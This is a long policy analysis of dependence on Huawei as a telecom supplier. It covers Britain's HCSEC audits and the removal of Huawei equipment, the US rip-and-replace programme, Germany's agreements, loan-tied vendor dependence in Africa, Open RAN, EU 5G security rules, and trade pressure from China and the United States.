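Auditors need access to the source code and to the process that turns it into working software, and they need to choose what they examine. At a meeting in Shanghai in June 2018, Huawei presented its procedure for managing components and some evidence that its staff followed it. The NCSC's experts then picked OpenSSL themselves and watched Huawei's engineers search the live development database for it. They found that Huawei let its developers use an unmanageable number of OpenSSL versions, some with known flaws. A vendor that selects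 the evidence can make a bad process look sound. For the same reason, the board objected in 2021 when a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to decide which products HCSEC tested.

An audit applies only to the version that the auditors examined, so the recipient also needs to be able to stop the vendor from installing a new version before it has been checked. In 2019 HCSEC had to analyse five versions of Huawei's 5G base station software for four operators, and the updates to each were very large. Even security fixes need checking. After HCSEC found serious flaws in Huawei's home broadband equipment that year, Huawei's repair introduced a command that switched off other protections.

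Audits also depend on independent skill, which was scarce even in Britain. HCSEC received 359 job applications between April and December 2015 and made 12 offers. Nine people accepted, and one of them withdrew before starting. By the end of 2018 it had 38 staff. Decisions in other countries could also affect its access to tools. When the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, the listing also covered HCSEC because it was part of Huawei UK, and this delayed some purchases of testing equipment. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved HCSEC to a separate company, still under Huawei's ultimate ownership, to escape the restrictions. The American rules also led Huawei to replace US components, so HCSEC had to examine unfamiliar hardware.

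Finally, someone must have the power to act on the findings. The HCSEC Oversight Board stressed that it had no say over what operators bought. One operator installed a Huawei text-message system despite problems with its evaluation, expecting to move later to a version that HCSEC could evaluate, but had not done so by the 2018 report. In extreme cases, the NCSC could tell Huawei to repair particular products, and it did so once in 2019, but it did not consider this a sustainable way to manage the risk.

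Replacing the old operating system shows how long it can take to fix a known problem. The board learned of the problem in the year covered by its 2018 report. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 percent of the affected circuit boards by the end of 2019 and another 35 percent during 2020, while 23 percent reached the end of their supported life. A quarter still needed work at the start of 2021. Engineers often had to visit the equipment, and some of it was too old to run the replacement software.

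If any of these conditions is missing, the others can be much less useful. Greece had a cooperative vendor with the skill to analyse the exchanges, but nobody was checking the software running in them. Papua New Guinea could get a review with outside help, but there is no public evidence that it could examine Huawei's later changes itself. By 2019 Britain had strong access and skill, but its supplier could not fix its own process quickly.

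### Did dependence weaken the audits?

Dependence on a supplier does not always lead to weak audits. Huawei's equipment was in most of Britain's large networks and would have been slow to replace, yet Britain persuaded Huawei to pay for the audit centre and open its source code to inspection. One likely reason is that Huawei wanted to keep selling in a large and prestigious market. Papua New Guinea also depended on Huawei, but it was a much smaller customer, relied on a Chinese loan and lacked Britain's pool of vetted specialists. The contrast suggests that skill, money and the value of the customer's market determine how much an audit can discover. But a comparison of only two countries that differ in so many ways cannot show how much each factor mattered.

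The Greek case suggests that skill and routine matter. Sweden did not use Greece's dependence on Ericsson to prevent an inspection. Vodafone failed to notice changes in its own exchanges, and when something went wrong it needed Ericsson's engineers to find the cause. Relying on the vendor's knowledge is a kind of dependence, but more money and training could have reduced it without changing vendors.

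Dependence probably had more effect on what happened after an audit. HCSEC described many of Huawei's process problems in a 2016 report, and Huawei rejected the findings. GCHQ had first demanded better control of the company's software versions in 2010, and the board was still criticising that control nine years later. Britain could have threatened to stop buying Huawei's products, but it had much less leverage over equipment already in the network, because switching that off would have hurt Britain badly.

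The timing fits this explanation. In 2018, while the government was reviewing who could supply its 5G networks, Huawei promised to spend US$2 billion over five years on improving its software. HCSEC had matched only one product by then, but eight by the end of 2019. Some of that progress came from work the engineers had begun in 2017, so the threat of lost sales may not explain all of it. Even so, the board found no overall improvement in software quality during 2020, the year the government decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks.

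## Replacing a foreign telecom supplier

In July 2020 the British government ordered phone companies to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Some MPs suspected the companies of exaggerating how hard this would be. Two weeks after the order, the technology chiefs of BT and Vodafone defended the timetable in Parliament. Their evidence, in the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee's *The Security of 5G* (2020), is a good account of why a network vendor is hard to replace.

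### Why new radios have to match the old ones

When operators moved from 3G to 4G, they could install one vendor's 4G equipment beside another's 3G equipment, because a phone used only one of the two at a time. In most early 5G networks, which are called *non-standalone*, a phone connects to 4G and 5G signals at once and combines their capacity, and the 5G radios depend on the 4G network. BT and Vodafone said that the 4G and 5G equipment therefore had to come from the same vendor.

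Vodafone also used a single RAN (radio access network) design, in which one vendor's equipment provides 2G, 3G and 4G at each base station. If that vendor is Huawei and the operator can no longer buy its 5G radios, the operator has to remove the Huawei 2G, 3G and 4G equipment from a site before it can offer 5G there. In 2020 Huawei supplied about two-thirds of BT's 4G radio network and a third of Vodafone's.

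Ministers took account of this link in the *Designated Vendor Direction*, the UK government's October 2022 legal order to operators. Its definition of a 5G network can include older 4G and 3G parts. If a phone used a Huawei 4G site together with another company's 5G site, all of that phone's traffic counted towards the limit on Huawei.

### Swapping a site

Adding 5G to an existing base station takes the site off air for a day or two. Vodafone's technology chief, Scott Petty, said changing the vendor takes two to three weeks. Engineers have to replan the site, switch everything off, remove the old equipment, then install and test the new equipment and connect it to the rest of the network. Some rooftop sites need a crane and a street closure.

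BT warned that a 2023 deadline would cause blackouts across the country. A rough calculation suggests this was too strong. BT had to replace equipment at 12,000 of its 18,000 sites, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Vodafone's UK rip and replace of Huawei kit going to plan*. Spread evenly from July 2020 to the end of 2023, the work would have covered about 67 sites a week. If each site were off air for three weeks, about 200 would have been down at any time, or roughly 1 percent of the network. Vodafone's head of networks later spoke of a few days per site, which would make the figure smaller.

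The outages would have been concentrated in cities, where BT had most of its Huawei equipment and neighbouring sites might have gone off air together. The pace was also a problem, because BT already planned to visit 4,000 extra sites by January 2023, about 30 a week, to meet an earlier limit on Huawei. The 2023 deadline would have more than doubled that rate, while the 2027 deadline let BT roughly maintain it.

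The age of the equipment matters as much as the amount. Mobile operators normally replace their radios every seven or eight years, so a long deadline lets them remove a supplier's equipment when they would have replaced it anyway. BT had estimated that cutting Huawei's share to 35 percent by 2023 would cost £500 million, and it said it could remove Huawei completely by 2027 for the same sum. Vodafone had just modernised its 4G network, so it expected to scrap equipment with years of use left.

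### Staff, spare parts and outside help

An operator's engineers know the system they work on every day, and the vendor has often trained them. *Indonesia is hooked on Huawei*, an article in the Australian think tank publication The Strategist, describes how Huawei set up training centres, ran workshops at universities and trained staff of Indonesia's military and national cyber agency. One Indonesian operator, XL Axiata, has outsourced network maintenance to Huawei. Three of the country's operators bought 70 percent of their network equipment from Huawei in 2024, though the figure leaves out Telkomsel, the largest operator. The article argues that these operators have become "price takers". The theory of switching costs predicts this, but the article gives no evidence that Huawei has raised its prices, and it attributes much of Huawei's success to low prices.

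The British operators depended less on Huawei's staff. They ran their networks with their own engineers and called on Huawei mainly for faults that only the manufacturer could fix. An outside party also held a copy of Huawei's software in escrow for BT to use if Huawei withdrew. In that case, BT planned to run its existing network without Huawei while it replaced the equipment. In 2020 the NCSC recommended creating a British capability to maintain Huawei equipment, in case sanctions stopped the company from doing so.

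### How American sanctions changed British policy

In January 2020 Britain decided to keep Huawei, with limits. Operators could not use its equipment in the network core, and by 2023 it could make up no more than 35 percent of the access network, the part that connects users. The United States then changed its export rules, and less than six months after setting these limits Britain decided to remove Huawei completely.

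The NCSC believed that the American trade blacklisting of Huawei in May 2019 had done limited damage, because the rules in most cases covered only products with more than 25 percent American content. Huawei had also stockpiled parts and was replacing some American components with chips designed by its subsidiary HiSilicon. British officials thought they could manage the resulting changes to its equipment.

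The May 2020 rule also applied to chips made outside the United States. A factory anywhere in the world that used certain American technology or equipment needed an American licence to supply Huawei with chips Huawei had helped design. Nearly all advanced chip production relied on such technology or equipment. The NCSC saw two legal ways for Huawei to continue. It could redesign its products around other companies' standard chips, which was risky given its record in software engineering and which Washington could easily block with another rule. Or it could develop chipmaking without American tools, which the NCSC thought would normally take decades. Britain's evaluation centre, HCSEC, would then have had to check equipment made with untested tools.

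The rule also seemed to stop Huawei from sending designs and software to HCSEC, so a decision by the United States, which had not sold Britain the equipment, threatened to shut down Britain's own audit. The NCSC feared that further American measures might prevent Huawei from supporting equipment already in British networks.

The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020) attributed the removal to the sanctions. Kevan Jones, an MP on the defence sub-committee, thought the real reason was geopolitics, and other MPs were pressing the prime minister to drop Huawei. The official explanation fits the timing, since the NCSC already knew about Huawei's poor software in January and still considered the risk manageable. By 2022 ministers were giving further reasons, including Chinese laws that could force companies to help the state and the danger of relying too much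 on one supplier. The sanctions probably explain the July 2020 decision better than they explain why Britain never reversed it.

The NCSC concluded that replacing all of Huawei's existing equipment quickly would endanger the networks far more than keeping it for a time. Huawei and Nokia were then the only major suppliers of fibre access equipment for fixed broadband, so banning Huawei would have left the country with one major supplier. The government therefore let Huawei stay in fibre networks for longer, although the NCSC said that in almost any other circumstances it would have advised against installing new Huawei equipment there too.

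### What the British removal cost and how far it has got

The House of Commons' *UK Telecommunications* (2020) records the culture secretary's estimate to Parliament that the restrictions would delay 5G by two to three years in total and cost up to £2 billion. The January limits had already delayed it by a year and cost up to £1 billion. The ban on new purchases added another year and up to £500 million, and removing existing equipment added hundreds of millions more. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport (2020) refused to publish the modelling, saying it contained commercially sensitive information.

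Outsiders therefore cannot check the figure, and the companies' own estimates are hard to reconcile with it. According to City A.M.'s *Vodafone and BT warn it may take five years and cost 'billions'*, Vodafone had said that a switch would cost it "single-figure billions". BT expected to pay £500 million, although Huawei's share of its radio equipment was twice as high as Vodafone's. Vodafone's newer equipment accounts for some of the gap. The timing may also account for some of it, because Vodafone gave its estimate while ministers were still deciding and a high figure could have influenced them.

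The direction of October 2022 turned the policy into binding deadlines.

| Deadline | What operators had to do |
|---|---|
| 31 July 2023 | Limit Huawei to 35 percent of 5G radio sites and traffic |
| 31 October 2023 | Limit Huawei to 35 percent of fibre access networks |
| 31 December 2023 | Remove Huawei from core functions |
| 31 December 2025 | Remove Huawei's high-capacity transmission equipment from the core |
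| 31 December 2027 | Remove Huawei from 5G networks completely |

Ministers originally wanted Huawei equipment out of the core by January 2023. They extended the deadline because a few operators, delayed by the pandemic and supply problems, might otherwise have had outages, according to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued*. BT still missed the later core deadline, though it met its targets for radio sites, according to ISPreview's *BT miss deadline to remove all Huawei kit from UK core network* (2024). So although the core has far fewer machines than the radio network, it was not easier for BT to clear.

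By March 2026, BT had removed Huawei from all of its 5G radio network and most of its 4G network, according to The Mainstream's *BT CTO says Ericsson and Nokia stepped up after Huawei exit* (2026). In Tarre's *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* (2026), a connectivity specialist blames the replacement work for London's 5G falling behind that of other British cities.

No public record shows whether every operator has met the deadlines. The direction went to 35 companies, and Ofcom collects information on their progress for ministers. When asked for a list of breaches, Ofcom replied that it did not hold one but that the government department would (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026).

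### The American programme

In the United States, by contrast, the largest operators did not depend on Huawei, but many small ones, often in rural areas, had bought equipment from Huawei or ZTE. Congress decided in a law signed in 2020 to pay the small operators to remove, replace and dispose of this equipment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecom regulator, runs the scheme, known as "rip and replace".

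The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) puts the approved cost estimates for replacing the equipment at $4.98 billion, but Congress first provided only $1.9 billion. In December 2024, Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion. The main group of companies, those with up to two million customers each, then had until 8 May 2026 to finish the replacement.

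By June 2026 the companies had certified 53 of 126 projects as complete, up from 13 six months earlier. The FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, about 30 percent of the estimated cost. Most companies that missed the deadline received extensions, and the FCC was still collecting progress reports that autumn. The agency repaid the loan in September with money from a sale of radio frequencies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026).

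Lack of money held the work back, since most of the completed projects finished after full funding arrived. But in the latest progress reports, 35 percent of companies had trouble getting replacement equipment, double the share six months earlier. Some cited rising prices and growing competition for it. A single deadline makes every company order from the same few vendors and hire the same few crews at once. Other companies were waiting for permits, some of them for federal land, or for better weather.

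The American scheme cost far more than BT's estimate for a much larger network. The figures are not directly comparable, because the FCC pays the full reasonable cost of a replacement, while BT could do much of the work through purchases it had already planned. Still, they show how expensive an unplanned replacement can be for a small company with a scattered network, and why the American government had to pay.

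### Germany's narrower agreement

Germany let operators keep Huawei's radios on their masts. In July 2024 the interior ministry agreed contracts with Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica (BMI, 2024). The operators must remove critical Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G cores by the end of 2026. By the end of 2029 they must also replace the critical functions of Huawei's and ZTE's management systems, which control the radio and transport networks.

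The first promise cost little. According to heise online's *5G networks*, Huawei had almost no role left in the three operators' cores, and ZTE was not present in German networks. The agreement therefore mainly required the operators to change software, which is far cheaper than visiting thousands of sites and deals with the part of a network that gives an attacker the most control. But much of the dependence remains, because the operators still need Huawei's updates and spare parts for their radios.

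The interior ministry is now preparing to go further and ban Chinese network technology, according to a Handelsblatt story summarised in Telecompaper's *German Weekly*. dasTECHNO's *Huawei-Verbot im 5G-Netz* (2026) reported in November that a draft security catalogue would classify every function of a 5G base station as critical. If that becomes law, German operators will face the slow rooftop work that the 2024 contracts let them avoid.

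### When the supplier also arranges the loan

Britain, the United States and Germany argued about who should pay for a replacement, but they had the money for one, which many poorer states lack. Arnold (2024), in *African agency in ICT infrastructure provider choice*, calls the position of these poorer states a dual dependency, because they rely on foreign companies for the technology and on foreign lenders for the money to buy it.

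In Arnold's model, a poorer government's freedom to choose its vendor depends on where its money comes from. A government that borrows mainly from China should have little freedom, because China ties its loans to hiring a Chinese contractor, whereas World Bank money goes to the most competitive bidder of any nationality. Arnold compared African states' sources of finance with the vendors they used and found that the model worked except in former French colonies, which had all contracted Huawei regardless of where their money came from.

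The exception means that finance cannot be the whole explanation. The direction of causation is also uncertain. Arnold's earlier paper, *Development aid and fiber-optic network providers*, found that high levels of Chinese aid nearly always went together with a Chinese vendor, but a government that already wanted Huawei would have had a good reason to ask China for a loan.

Projects in Uganda and Zambia suggest that the usual Chinese package of construction and finance can cost more than conventional funding. Governments may accept it because the contractor can advance the initial capital, which a state with poor credit might not find elsewhere. Some loans are secured against future oil revenue, and sometimes one set of guarantees covers several projects. *Chinese Telecommunications Companies in Africa* (Cissé, 2022) adds that some of the loans can be spent only on Chinese equipment, and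 that Huawei and ZTE then maintain the networks for years.

Borrowing of this kind makes it harder to change vendors. The government owes the old loan either way, but to switch it also needs a new loan for the replacement, probably from a different lender, and it risks a dispute over the network spreading to a road or power station covered by the same guarantees. Without new finance, a government may be legally free to change vendors but unable to do so.

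Ethiopia's only phone company was owned by the state. In 2006 the company signed a contract worth about US$1.5 billion with ZTE, which became its sole equipment supplier and arranged Chinese credit to pay for the work. In 2013 it divided an expansion worth about US$1.6 billion between ZTE and Huawei, again with Chinese finance. Having two vendors gave Ethiopia more room to bargain, but both answered to the Chinese state. Ethiopia was still able to give part of ZTE's share of the work to Ericsson, a Swedish company, after a dispute with ZTE over the cost of upgrading existing equipment.

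Official Chinese loans also provide only part of the sector's funding. Africa's telecom and digital sector attracted about US$7 billion of investment in 2018, including US$4.8 billion from private companies and US$550 million from China, according to figures that Cissé cites. Dual dependency therefore describes a government building a national fibre network better than it describes a large private operator such as South Africa's MTN, which can raise its own money but still has only a few vendors to choose from.

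### Has Open RAN made it easier to switch?

In a conventional base station, one vendor supplies the antennas, processors and software, and the connections between them are partly its own design. Open RAN is an effort to standardise those connections so that an operator can buy each part from a different company. If it worked well, an operator could replace a distrusted vendor's software without changing the radios, and smaller companies could compete with the big vendors.

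In 2020 Vodafone expected to use Open RAN on a large scale in British cities by 2024 or 2025. The technology was still in trials, and nobody had used it widely to run 2G, 3G, 4G and 5G together. BT expected to wait until 2026 or 2027 for Open RAN to be ready. By then BT would already have replaced much of its Huawei equipment with conventional equipment, which it needed to use for seven years to recover the cost.

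Vodafone chose Samsung as its main Open RAN partner and planned to replace Huawei at about 2,500 British sites. It then merged with the operator Three, and in September 2025 the new company, VodafoneThree, gave Ericsson about 10,000 sites under an eight-year contract and Nokia about 7,000. TelecomTV's *Samsung squeezed out of VodafoneThree's £2bn UK network refresh* describes this as the apparent end of Vodafone's Open RAN plans in Britain. It also doubts that the country will meet its goal of carrying 35 percent of mobile traffic over Open RAN by 2030, and describes the market as increasingly a "de facto Ericsson/Nokia duopoly".

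Open RAN has not made it cheaper for British operators to replace Huawei. It could not have helped much with the first switch, because the old Huawei equipment lacked the new standard connections and engineers had to remove it anyway. The benefit would have come the next time an operator changed vendors. Instead, the removal deadlines pushed operators towards the vendors that could deliver at once, so Britain now depends more on two other suppliers. Both are European, which reduces the political risk, but a serious fault in either company's software could affect a larger share of the country than before.

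Open RAN may do better elsewhere. Samsung is due to supply it to Vodafone in several European countries, mostly at new sites, where there is no old equipment to match. Buying parts from several companies also creates extra work, since someone has to test every combination, check its security and find out whose product is at fault when a site fails. An operator that pays one specialist firm to do all this may find that firm just as hard to replace.

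## Imposing security rules on a foreign telecom supplier

In 2021 Germany's parliament passed a law that let the interior ministry ban phone companies from using a distrusted vendor's components. The ministry reached its first agreement with the operators three years later, which left Huawei's radios on the masts. Several other European governments also found it easier to pass a security law than to use it against a supplier already in the network. The EU is useful for studying why, because its 27 governments received the same advice in the same month but relied on Huawei to very different degrees.

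### What the EU advised in 2020

On 29 January 2020 the EU published its 5G toolbox, a list of measures for reducing security risks in the new networks. It was drawn up by the NIS Cooperation Group, through which national governments work on cybersecurity with the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency. The toolbox had no legal force. It contained eight strategic measures and 11 technical ones (5G Observatory, *5G cybersecurity toolbox implementation*).

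Most of the measures concerned operators. Governments were to strengthen their regulators, audit phone companies, control the outside firms that maintain networks, and make sure each operator had more than one vendor. The most contested measure concerned vendors. Each government was to judge how risky a vendor was, restrict the risky ones in sensitive parts of the network, and exclude them where necessary.

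The Group proposed three criteria for that judgment: the likelihood that a foreign government would interfere with the vendor, for example through close ties or laws without democratic checks; the vendor's ability to keep supplying; and the quality of its products and security practices. Only the last requires anyone to examine equipment, so a government with no equivalent of Britain's evaluation centre could still restrict a vendor because of the laws of the vendor's home country. Small states could therefore use the rule, but it also exposed them to accusations of discriminating by nationality, which China has made ever since.

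The *Second report on Member States' Progress in implementing the EU Toolbox* (NIS Cooperation Group, 2023) gives the number of governments that had carried out each measure.

| Measure | States, mid-2020 | States, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger powers for regulators | 6 | 23 |
| Audits of operators | 7 | 18 |
| Controls on outside maintenance firms and vendor support | 5 | 12 |
| Several vendors for each operator | 2 | 9 |
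| A balance of vendors across the country | 1 | 3 |

Measures spread fastest when a government could carry them out by instructing its own regulator and phone companies. Eighteen states were auditing operators regularly, some every four months and others every two years. Rules on vendor diversity spread slowly because they require a second vendor willing to serve the market at a reasonable price, and several governments said their countries were too small to attract one. Five governments said they had not acted on the national balance of vendors because they saw no national dependence to correct.

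### Having the power and using it

By May 2023, 21 EU member states had passed laws allowing them to restrict high-risk vendors, and ten had used them. Fourteen had no restrictions in place or in preparation. The number that had imposed restrictions rose slowly and was still ten in February 2024, when Euronews (2024) reported that almost every member state had the legal means to impose them. It had reached 11 by August (Kroet, 2024, *Eleven EU countries took 5G security measures to ban Huawei, ZTE*) and 13 by January 2026, when the Commission proposed new legislation (LexisNexis).

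The laws were often strong. Nineteen governments told the NIS Cooperation Group that they could order operators to remove equipment already installed, and 17 had or were preparing powers to block new installations. Five required operators to get permission before deploying 5G equipment. But 12 laws or drafts gave operators time to comply, on average between two and seven years. The longer periods roughly match the normal replacement cycle for radios.

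Four of the ten governments that had imposed restrictions kept their scope confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the restrictions covered the radio network or only the core. In at least eight member states, one or more operators had switched from Huawei or ZTE to Ericsson or Nokia when they bought 5G radios, in some cases before their government had made a decision. They may have expected a ban or received a better offer. In at least two states, an operator had switched in the other direction.

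Uneven rules also create a problem that no single government can solve, because a phone company or factory may depend on networks in several countries, and even the strictest government has no authority over equipment outside its borders. The Group rated the risk of problems spreading between countries as moderate to high, and the risk that the Union as a whole would remain dependent on high-risk vendors as very high. In June 2023, the European Commission's *Implementation of the 5G cybersecurity toolbox* went further, calling the national decisions to restrict or exclude Huawei and ZTE justified, but the Commission could not oblige other governments to do the same.

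### The proposal to make restrictions binding

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act, known as CSA2, which would make the toolbox's central recommendation on vendors binding. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2* (2026) explains that operators would have to phase out high-risk vendors' components in the key parts of 5G networks. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes Cybersecurity Act 2*, mobile operators would have at most 36 months to do so after the EU published its list of high-risk vendors, and later legislation would set the timetable for fixed and satellite networks.

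Britain gave its operators almost seven and a half years to remove Huawei from 5G, more than twice as long as the EU's limit would allow. In October the chief executives of 17 European operators warned that compulsory removal could use up the money they needed for 5G and 6G and disrupt service, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026). The newspaper belongs to the Chinese state, and operators have an interest in a longer deadline. Their warning has some support from Britain, where BT warned in 2020 that removing Huawei within three years would cause blackouts, though BT probably overstated the danger.

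Without waiting for the law, the Commission formally recommended in May that member states keep Huawei and ZTE out of their connectivity infrastructure. The Next Web's *Brussels reissues its Huawei warning, six years on* (2026) points out that the Commission had given roughly the same advice in 2020. China had already threatened to retaliate. In June it asked the EU at the World Trade Organization to delete or substantially rewrite the provisions on high-risk suppliers, according to *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026) in Global Times, another Chinese state newspaper.

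Several European governments asked the Council's lawyers whether the EU had the competence to pass such a law, according to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026). The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and excluding a vendor because of its home government looks a lot like a national security decision. Governments also wanted clearer methods for identifying high-risk vendors and more say in politically sensitive cases.

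The Commission's draft would let the EU designate a whole country as a source of cyber risk, then treat suppliers with ties to that country as high-risk and exclude them from essential infrastructure. At the end of November, the member states reportedly dropped the power to designate countries because they feared Chinese economic retaliation. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security risks* (Kitson, 2026) and *Cybersecurity Act* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026) both cite Politico for this. The EU would keep the power to ban individual companies' equipment, including Huawei's, but regulators would have to make a case against each company, including any new Chinese vendor.

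None of this is law yet. In September the Council was still examining the text and the European Parliament had only appointed a lead negotiator, according to Freshfields (2026). Almost seven years after the toolbox, a European government can still keep Huawei in its 5G network.

### Reliance, alliances, trade and income

A country's dependence on Huawei does not reliably predict how strictly it regulates the company. Germany was heavily dependent and imposed mild restrictions late. The Danish consultancy Strand Consult estimated in 2022 that Huawei supplied 59 percent of the country's 5G radio equipment. But Britain ordered Huawei's complete removal from 5G even though the company had supplied two-thirds of BT's 4G radio network. Greece has no framework for high-risk vendors, although its largest mobile operator, Cosmote, chose Ericsson for 5G and a restriction on Huawei would have cost it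 little.

Cullen International's *National frameworks for high risk suppliers in Europe* (2026) covers the EU member states, Norway, Switzerland and the UK. In March 2026, Bulgaria, Greece, Hungary and Switzerland had no established framework, and Croatia had only a proposal. These exceptions are hard to reconcile with most of the simple explanations.

Alliance with the United States through NATO does not explain well which governments were strict. Bulgaria, Greece, Hungary and Croatia were less strict despite being members, and Sweden banned Huawei and ZTE more than three years before it joined. Membership in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) is a better explanation. All five countries acted against Huawei between 2018 and 2022. They share intelligence so closely that they may have trusted the same warnings, or worried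 more about losing access to each other's secrets.

Trade with China seems to have affected what governments worried about more reliably than what they decided about Huawei. Australia sold about a third of its exports to China and was still among the first to exclude Huawei from 5G, in August 2018. Germany, whose carmakers also depend on Chinese buyers, hesitated for years.

Income is a poor guide too. Switzerland is one of the richest countries in the world and Bulgaria one of the poorest in the EU, and neither has a framework. India left Huawei and ZTE out of its 5G trials in 2021, a year after Indian and Chinese soldiers killed each other in a border clash. India was much poorer than any EU member and was not a formal American ally. Its conflict with China explains the decision better than its income or alliances.

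A few exceptions can show that no single factor decides the outcome, but not how much each factor matters. The factors also overlap, since rich countries tend to have more allies and more regulators. Counting legal frameworks gives a law that a government has never used the same weight as Sweden's ban. Counting the governments that have imposed restrictions is better, but still unreliable because some decisions are confidential. The evidence therefore does not rule out an effect of reliance on Huawei. If there is one, it probably affects how long governments wait and how much they exempt, as in Germany.

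### Chinese threats and what came of them

The Faroe Islands, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom with about 50,000 people, live mainly from fish and sell salmon to China. In December 2019 the Danish newspaper *Berlingske* reported on a recording that a Faroese broadcaster had made by accident while preparing an interview. In it, a senior official told a minister that China's ambassador had promised the Faroese government a free-trade deal if the islands' phone company, Føroya Tele, chose Huawei for 5G, and no deal if it did not. The ambassador denied making any threat. The Faroese government had obtained a court order to stop the broadcaster from airing the recording, which suggests that it feared publicity.

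Føroya Tele had used Huawei for its 4G network but built its 5G network with Ericsson. China had offered something the islands did not yet have, so by refusing they gave up a hoped-for gain, and their existing salmon sales were not affected. The official's account is also second-hand, and nobody outside the meeting knows how firmly the ambassador spoke.

In October 2020, on the advice of the armed forces and the security police, the Swedish telecom regulator barred companies bidding for 5G frequencies from using Huawei and ZTE equipment in their networks. Operators also had to remove the two suppliers' existing equipment from central functions by January 2025. The regulator attached the condition to the radio licences, which every operator needed and only the state could grant, so it did not need power over Huawei. Huawei sued, and the Swedish courts upheld the ban in 2021 and again on appeal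 in 2022.

China's foreign ministry warned that Sweden's ban on Huawei could hurt Swedish companies. Ericsson competes with Huawei and had more reason than most firms to welcome the ban, but its chief executive lobbied the trade minister to reverse it because he feared for the company's Chinese business. In the second quarter of 2021, Ericsson's sales in mainland China fell by 2.5 billion kronor, roughly US$300 million, compared with a year earlier. That July it won about 2 percent of a large 5G contract led by China Mobile, down from 11 percent in the previous round. Sweden kept the ban because the loss China imposed on Ericsson was too small, or fell on too few people, to change the government's mind.

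China put broader pressure on Australia. In 2020 it imposed heavy duties on Australian barley and wine, and its embassy gave journalists a list of 14 grievances that included Australia's exclusion of Huawei. The immediate trigger was Australia's call for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, so the Huawei decision was at most one cause among several. China removed the duties in 2023 and 2024, and Australia continued to exclude Huawei.

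In all three cases the pressure went through trade. There is no public evidence that China threatened to withhold software fixes or spare parts from any of these countries' networks. One likely reason is that such a threat would have proved the critics right. A vendor that stopped supporting a customer on political orders would frighten its other customers, including the much larger number still buying. Duties on wine don't carry that risk. China can also impose them before a ban takes effect, lift them when relations improve and aim them at a company or industry that will complain to its own government.

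The governments that resisted were also the ones whose decisions became public, since a government that dropped a rule for fear of Chinese retaliation would have no reason to announce it. The EU reportedly backed away from naming countries, which may be a rare visible case of this, though some governments also doubted that the EU had the legal authority to act. If fear of trade losses was the main reason, it had more effect on the EU's draft than actual trade losses had on Sweden's ban.

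### American pressure on governments that kept Huawei

The United States sold no radio networks, so it could not offer a replacement of its own or threaten to withdraw one. Instead, it used its position as a military and intelligence partner. In February 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo warned in Budapest that Huawei equipment would make it harder for America to work with its partners. Hungary announced later that year that Huawei would help build its 5G network. In March 2019 the American ambassador in Berlin wrote to Germany's economics minister that the United States might share less intelligence if Huawei took part in German 5G. Germany did not ban the company, and there is no public sign that the United States carried out the threat.

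Threats to cut intelligence sharing are hard to carry out because the sharing benefits both sides. A cut would also have hurt American forces stationed in Germany. Arms sales were easier for Washington to use as leverage. The United Arab Emirates had agreed to buy F-35 fighter jets, but American officials worried that Huawei's 5G network would let China collect information about them. The Emirates suspended the talks in December 2021 and kept Huawei, losing access to the aircraft and leaving the United States without the rule it wanted.

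Kenya and Ethiopia also kept buying from Huawei. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *No One Waits for Washington*, a short essay on the two countries, describes American officials urging Kenya to reconsider Huawei while Kenya was planning its 5G network. Kenyan ministries went on to use the company for government cloud services, national data centres and a planned technology city. In 2021 the United States sanctioned Ethiopian officials over human rights abuses in the war in the north of the country. Those sanctions did not target telecom policy, so the fact that Ethiopia kept buying is weak evidence about whether pressure over Huawei works.

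The May 2020 export rule did more than any other American measure to change another country's rules. It cut Huawei off from advanced chips, so British officials could no longer vouch for the company's future products, and Britain went from a 35 percent limit on Huawei to complete removal. For more than a year before that, Washington had unsuccessfully lobbied London to exclude Huawei. The export rule succeeded because it left Britain with a worse product to buy, whatever Britain decided about the American request. The United States could impose it because it supplied parts to Huawei, which in turn supplied Britain.

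### The case for recipient agency

*Unpacking China's Digital Ascent in the Global South* (El Kadi, 2025) argues that the many accounts that treat Huawei's presence in poorer countries as proof of Chinese control overlook the governments that invited the company in. El Kadi conducted 107 interviews in Algeria and Egypt between 2021 and 2024, including 25 with current or former Huawei and ZTE staff, 14 with people at their Western competitors and 13 with policymakers. She had also worked in Huawei's Algiers office, which gave her unusual access and perhaps some sympathy for the company's view of itself.

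Her clearest example of a government forcing Huawei to act concerns smartphones. Algeria, short of foreign currency after oil prices fell, banned imports of about 900 products in 2018, including mobile phones. To keep the market, Huawei opened an assembly plant in Algiers with a local partner in January 2019. The plant employed about 140 Algerians, and its planned output soon doubled to 30,000 phones a month. Huawei's share of the Algerian phone market rose from about 6 percent to 12.3 percent by August 2020. But the workers assembled kits made in China, a practice Algerian officials called "disguised import". In January 2021 the government banned the kits as well, and production stopped.

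Algeria twice changed the rules and Huawei had to adjust both times, which a company in control of the country would not have accepted. The government could do this because Algerians could buy another brand of phone. Cutting off network equipment would have been harder, and El Kadi gives no instance of either government imposing a security rule on Huawei's networks. In 2024 Algeria's president ordered officials to award the company a large government data centre without an open tender, citing urgency and the need for "digital sovereignty". Data that Algeria had kept in Europe and elsewhere would move to this centre, which a Chinese company designed.

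Huawei conceded factories and training more readily than technology. Its academies mostly taught students to operate Huawei equipment, and its Cairo laboratory worked on applications while the company did its advanced research elsewhere. According to El Kadi, Western firms limited what they shared in similar ways. These limits matter more for oversight than the factory does, because engineers who can run a network may still be unable to find out what its software does.

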